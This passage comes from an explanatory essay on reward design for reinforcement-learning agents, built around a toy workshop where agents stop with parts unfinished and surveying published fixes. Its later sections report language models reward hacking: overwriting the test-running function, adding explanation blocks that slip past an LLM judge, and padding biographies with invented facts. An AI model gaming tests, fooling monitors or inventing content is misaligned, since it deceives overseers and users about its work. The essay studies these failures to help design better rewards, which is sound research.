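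Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ProCredit*, use a similar reward for language-model agents that carry out tasks in phone and computer apps. Each task comes with acceptance checks, such as whether the wake-up alarm now has the right time. During training, a program reruns the checks after every turn, and the agent's reward is the change in the share it has passed. Over a whole attempt, the score is

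$$S = R + 0.5\,\Phi_T$$

where $R$ is 1 if every check passes and 0 otherwise, and $\Phi_T$ is the share that pass at the end. An agent that passes nine checks out of ten and declares the task done scores 0.45, while one that passes all ten scores 1.5. Looking something up earns nothing, and undoing earlier progress loses the reward for it.

On AppWorld, a collection of such tasks, the smallest of three models completed 71.5% of the standard test tasks after this training, compared with 67.5% for the best method that rewarded only the final outcome. The gap was 0.2 points for the largest model. Adding $\Phi_T$ to the final score without crediting the turns that made the progress did not help the smallest model, so the timing of the credit mattered.

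Ma and colleagues also found that discounting these rewards shortened the agents' attempts and caused them to fail the harder tasks. An attempt ends when the agent declares the task complete or runs out of turns, so this is probably the published result closest to the workshop's prediction about discounting. However, the agents may have just explored less, so the result doesn't show that they knowingly left work undone.

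It also makes sense to remove the discount, or nearly remove it, alongside this repair. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) shows that in episodes of at most $H$ steps, a discount factor of at least $(1-\xi)^{1/H}$ keeps the bias towards early success within $\xi$. For a 1% bias over 20 steps, that is about 0.9995. Changing the discount can't replace the repair, because under the original count reward even a factor of 1 only produces a tie.

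A designer who wants speed can reward it separately. *CrossEnv* (2026) gives an agent up to 0.85 for the share of checks passed, 0.10 for passing all of them with a valid final answer, and up to 0.05 for using few turns. The agent gets the speed bonus only if it completes the task, so it can't earn the bonus by quitting early. But the completion bonus is small. If an agent has passed nine of ten equally weighted checks, and trying for the tenth is as likely to undo three others as to succeed, it has a higher expected reward if it stops.

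All of these rewards depend on the test for "finished", and training will favour whatever passes that test with the least work. A better inspection takes more work, but the designer can inspect fewer parts. Suppose the agent earns 1 if five parts are on the bench and one of them, chosen at random after the agent stops, passes inspection. If the agent has finished $k$ parts, its expected return is $0.99^{5+3k}\times k/5$, which is 0.818 for five and 0.674 for four. Finishing all five is still the best policy when only one part is inspected, but the reward is noisier than if all five were.

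### Adding a bonus for each finished part

A designer who wants to keep the count can add a bonus to it. Suppose the agent receives $1+bk$ for stopping with five parts on the bench, $k$ of them finished. With a discount factor of 0.99, its return is

$$0.99^{5+3k}\,(1+bk)$$

Finishing one more part is worthwhile if the extra bonus outweighs three more steps of delay:

$$0.99^3\,[1+b(k+1)] > 1+bk \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad b > \frac{0.0297}{0.9703-0.0297\,k}$$

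The bonus has to exceed 0.0306 for the first part ($k=0$) and 0.0349 for the fifth ($k=4$). The requirement rises because each delay also shrinks the bonuses for the parts already finished. Below 0.0306 the agent finishes no parts, above 0.0349 it finishes all of them, and in between it stops with some done.

| Parts finished | Return with b = 0.02 | Return with b = 0.033 | Return with b = 0.05 |
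|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9510 | 0.9510 | 0.9510 |
| 1 | 0.9412 | 0.9532 | 0.9689 |
| 2 | 0.9312 | 0.9544 | 0.9849 |
| 3 | 0.9209 | 0.9548 | 0.9991 |
| 4 | 0.9104 | 0.9542 | 1.0115 |
| 5 | 0.8997 | 0.9529 | 1.0224 |

With a bonus of 0.033, the best policy finishes three parts, but the returns of all six policies are within 0.004 of each other, so a real agent could learn any of them. The designer should set the bonus well above the minimum. Even a 2% chance of ruining a part at each finishing step, on top of the discount, raises the minimum bonus for finishing all five parts to 0.153.

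For a short-sighted agent, no bonus of this kind is large enough. At a discount factor of 0.9, the agent does best by finishing at most three parts, however large $b$ is, because three more steps of delay reduce the value of everything it has accumulated by 27%. At any discount factor below about 0.928, no value of $b$ makes the fifth part worth finishing.

One fix is to give larger bonuses for later parts. *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* tested this on a chain of 60 states with subgoals. Agents learned significantly faster when the subgoal rewards rose towards the goal than when they were equal, partly because the rise offset the discounting. But a reward design with no subgoals also beat the equal rewards, so adding subgoals does not always help. In the workshop with a discount factor of 0.99, bonuses rising from just over 0.0306 for the first part to just over 0.0345 for the fifth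 would be enough.

The designer could also give each bonus as soon as the agent finishes the part. The minimum is then the same for every part, 0.0303 at a discount factor of 0.99 and 0.335 at 0.9. But with spare stock, the agent could keep making parts to collect more bonuses, and if it can damage a part and repair it, it could collect the same bonus twice. *ELLA* (2021), a method that rewards agents for completing simple instructions on the way to a harder one, prevents such loops by giving each instruction's bonus at most once per episode. It also subtracts the bonuses at the end of a successful episode, so that success is worth no more than before. An agent that fails keeps its bonuses, so a designer who copied this rule would have to make four bonuses worth less than the final reward. Otherwise, the agent would do best to stop at four parts.

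A very large bonus causes a different problem: the agent ignores other rewards. In *Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2022), agents in a two-room grid earned a bonus for stopping at the hallway between the rooms. At the largest of four bonus settings, they took the shortest path there regardless of the other rewards along the way. A workshop bonus on that scale would similarly outweigh a penalty for wasting stock or wearing out a tool.

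### Comparing the result with a target design

If the designer has a complete model of the desired object, the reward can measure how closely the result matches it. In *Brick-by-Brick*, Chung, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained agents to build with LEGO bricks from pictures of a target. They measured similarity as the volume shared by the build and the target, divided by the volume that at least one of them occupies. The agent earned the change in this score for each brick that lay at least half inside the target, and nothing for any other brick. It had no stop action, and the episode ended when it had used its allowance of bricks.

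The agents built recognisable digits, airplanes, monitors and tables, but struggled with details such as wings and table legs. Chung and colleagues point out that a table with a missing leg can look identical to a complete one in the three views the agent received. Their reward used the full shape, so a missing leg lowered it during training, but would not have lowered a reward computed from those views. A leg is also a small share of a table's volume, so it was probably a small share of the reward.

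As a side effect of the half-brick rule, the agent receives 0 instead of a penalty for a misplaced brick, even though that brick lowers the final similarity.

Similarity can fail in the workshop simply because an untouched blank may already look much like a finished part. Suppose finishing removes 10% of the blank's volume, so that a blank scores 0.9, and stopping gives the agent the average score of its five parts. Quitting then returns 0.856, while finishing returns 0.818. The agent will finish everything only if a blank scores below about 0.85. For precise work, where the last few shavings matter most, the designer would have to replace the similarity score with a tolerance, which brings back a test for "finished". The comparison also needs a design for every order, and good parts that differ from the design lose points.

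### Remembering which subtasks are done

A *reward machine* is a small automaton that tracks the agent's progress through a task and determines the reward from it. *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Unordered Tasks* (Levina, Pappas and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that has to take boxes to a station, one at a time and in any order. The number of uncollected boxes reaches zero when the agent picks up the last one, but the machine reaches its final state only when that box arrives at the station. The agent earns 1 at that point and 0 before it, so it would earn nothing if it picked up the last box and stopped.

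The drawback of a reward machine is the number of states it can need. For a workshop making five interchangeable parts, it needs only 21, one for each combination of open and finished parts. If the five parts are all different and the agent can make them in any order, it needs $3^5 = 243$, and for ten different parts it needs 59,049. In experiments by Levina and colleagues, ordinary reward machines ran out of memory with more than five boxes. Their method learns a separate policy for each subtask and a rule for choosing the next one, so the amount it has to learn grows only in proportion to the number of subtasks. It learned fastest in all three test environments, including one with deliveries of eight boxes.

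They also tried giving this agent a reward of 1 for each subtask, regardless of how long the whole task took. In an environment where the agent had to steer into moving balls, it settled on worse overall solutions. Slowing down before touching one ball sometimes leaves the agent better placed for the next, and a separate reward for each ball doesn't encourage that. A bonus per finished part could have the same drawback if the way the agent finishes one part affects the next.

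These changes still require a test of whether each part is finished. Levina and colleagues assume the agent can detect whether each subtask is complete, but if a sensor reports an unfinished part as finished, the machine will record it as finished.

### Giving no reward for trivial work

*SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang et al., 2026) trains language models to write specifications for programs in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. A specification states what a program guarantees about its output. The checker can prove that a program meets its specification, but every program meets a specification that guarantees nothing.

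Huang and colleagues use a reward with four stages. The model earns 0.05 for a readable file, another 0.15 if the file compiles, another 0.30 if the proof succeeds, and up to 0.50 more for the share of deliberately wrong outputs that the specification rules out. An empty specification could therefore earn 0.50, while a serious attempt that failed the proof would earn 0.20. The same kind of incentive led a model to submit dummy Lua programs. Huang and colleagues remove this incentive by giving trivial specifications a reward of 0.

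After training, the largest model's proof success rate on a set of harder programs rose from 5.4% to 10.4%, and the share of wrong outputs its specifications ruled out rose from 18.2% to 24.3%. A smaller model trained without the reward for passing the proof ruled out even more wrong outputs, but it passed fewer proofs than it had before reinforcement learning. The reward was not tested without the rule against trivial specifications, so that rule may have contributed little to the gains.

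The extra checking was affordable. Generating about 58,000 wrong outputs cost roughly $250, and scoring took nearly half of each training step. A specification that rules out every wrong output on the list may still be incomplete.

In the workshop, a ban on trivial work might withhold the reward if any part is an untouched blank. The agent could then take one working step on each part and stop after 10 actions, for a return of 0.904, while finishing every part would still return 0.818. The rule changes the minimum work needed to earn the reward, so it solves the problem only if that minimum is finishing every part.

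*RUBAS* (2026), a method for training safer agents, has two rules of this kind. A response with no written reasoning loses 0.6, which a model could presumably avoid by writing a few empty words. A response cut off by the length limit receives a fixed −0.5 because it counts as incomplete, but "complete" only means that the model stopped by itself. A workshop penalty for running out of time would likewise give the agent another reason to quit.

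### Penalising known exploits

Osei kept a flawed count and added a penalty for the ways an agent had exploited it. The agent is a simulated cleaning robot on a small grid with four patches of dirt and a bin. A sensor counts the cells that don't look dirty. The robot can raise this count by covering dirt with a rug or by picking it up, but the true objective is the number of patches it takes to the bin. Picking up dirt raises the count whether or not the robot delivers it, so it resembles opening a part. Episodes last 40 steps, and the robot has no stop action.

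The robot trained on the sensor scored 23 out of a possible 24 and delivered nothing. Osei then trained another robot with a penalty of 2 for each patch it covered, and for any dirt it was still carrying at the end. It also scored 23, covered nothing and delivered two of the four patches.

Osei proved that the rise in the count always equals the number of deliveries plus the number of penalised events. For the second robot, the figures were

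$$3 = 2 + 1$$

The robot had covered no dirt, so the one penalised event must have been a patch that it picked up and never delivered. The paper nonetheless describes the final policy as free of abandonment. The penalty stopped the robot from covering dirt, but one of the three jobs it began was still unfinished when time ran out.

The equation also shows why the method is of limited use. Subtracting the penalised events from the rise in the count gives exactly the number of deliveries, so a designer who can detect those events could reward deliveries directly. Likewise, penalising open parts in the workshop takes the same inspection as rewarding finished ones. With a discount factor of 0.99, a penalty of just over 0.0297 for each part left open is enough to make the agent finish all five.

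The effect of the penalty alone is also unclear, because half of the second robot's training data came from 20 demonstrations of honest cleaning. In an earlier version, the program gradually overwrote these demonstrations, and the robot's performance fell back towards the first robot's. Both robots trained and worked on a single layout.

### Filtering what the agent learns from

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) describes a method that leaves the reward unchanged and controls which experiences the agent learns from. The agent first learns to predict rewards from data that contain no reward hacking. When a later step's reward differs noticeably from the prediction, the method runs two short trial trainings, one with the new step and one without. It scores both resulting policies using the agent's current predictions,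 and discards the step if including it lowers the score.

The method was tested on four grid puzzles and three simulated robots, with ten runs of each. In every environment, agents trained with it did about as well as agents trained on the true reward, while ordinary agents learned to hack. On the robot tasks, training took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long. The method needed clean data, but not much. In one puzzle, 300 steps of clean training protected every run, and with none the method made no difference. Punishing the agent for suspicious steps worked less well than discarding them, because the punishments also discouraged hacking in the trial trainings and made it harder to detect there.

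Premature stopping would be a difficult case for this method. Most of the test environments contained a source of surprising rewards, such as a hidden button worth 50 points. But a workshop agent that quits with five unfinished parts receives a reward of 1, the same as a careful worker who stops with five finished ones. If the agent has learned from the worker's records that five parts on the bench are worth 1, the reward for the shortcut is not surprising, so the method never examines it. Opryshko and colleagues acknowledge this limit, giving the example of a *CoastRunners* agent that had already learned to value the boosts and would therefore accept the experience of circling for them.

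### Monitoring for cheating during training

A designer can also have a monitor look for cheating during training. *Steering RL Training* compared several ways of doing this with Qwen3-4B, a small language model that was learning to solve programming problems. The model earned a reward of 3 for passing the tests and 0.5 for correct formatting, but it could also pass by overwriting the function that ran the tests. Without intervention, the model found this loophole within about 100 training steps in every run, and the trained models cheated 79% of the time.

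The study either penalised the answers that a monitor flagged or dropped them from training, with three runs of each version. A perfect monitor reduced cheating to about 0% with penalties and 0.9% with dropping. A monitor that was right 90% of the time let one of the three penalised runs learn to cheat. The arithmetic explains how. An undetected cheat earned 3.5 and a detected one 0.5, so cheating averaged

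$$0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 3.5 = 0.8$$

while an honest but wrong answer earned 0.5. On problems the model could rarely solve, cheating was still the better bet. A larger penalty would reverse this, but it would also do more damage whenever the monitor flagged an honest answer.

In the workshop, a monitor that withholds the reward from agents that quit early has to catch only about 14% of them to make finishing the better policy. But an untrained agent almost never finishes five parts, so even if the monitor catches it nine times in ten, quitting still earns more than anything else it has tried.

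A follow-up study, *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026), suggests that monitors are less reliable than these results imply. It used ten runs per version and longer training on the programming task, and penalised answers flagged by a second language model or by a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity. In most runs, the model still learned to cheat. The earlier study's probe had worked well as a penalty, but its training examples included this loophole, and the new probe's did not.

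The models learned to exploit the monitors' weaknesses. When a language model was the judge, the share of cheating answers that ended with a block of explanation rose from 5% to 29%, and the judge missed such answers more often. Simulated monitors that made mistakes at random did at least as well as the real ones, even at 70% accuracy, because random mistakes have no pattern to exploit. This supports choosing parts at random for inspection, although agents could still exploit a defect that the inspector always overlooks.

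Easier problems also reduced cheating. With no monitor, all the runs on the hardest set of problems learned to cheat, compared with 60% on the easiest. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), another test environment for reward hacking, penalties kept cheating below 20% while still letting the model improve at the real task. But these penalties required knowing during training which answers were cheats, and a designer with a flawed reward may not know that.

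One environment in the follow-up study has an open-ended count. The model writes short biographies and earns the sum of three scores, for the number of facts, the proportion that are true and the quality of the writing. It learned to add many invented facts, because they raised the first score more than they lowered the second. Simple versions of both monitors failed to reduce this. Wong and colleagues then made the judge more capable and more sensitive and used easier prompts, which cut the rate of this behaviour by 86 percentage points. Similar changes to the probe, which dropped flagged answers instead of penalising them, cut it by only 9 points. The reward already measured both the number of facts and the proportion that were true, so multiplying the two would have counted only true facts. Invented facts would then have earned nothing, but they wouldn't have lowered the reward, so the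 model could still have padded its biographies with guesses.
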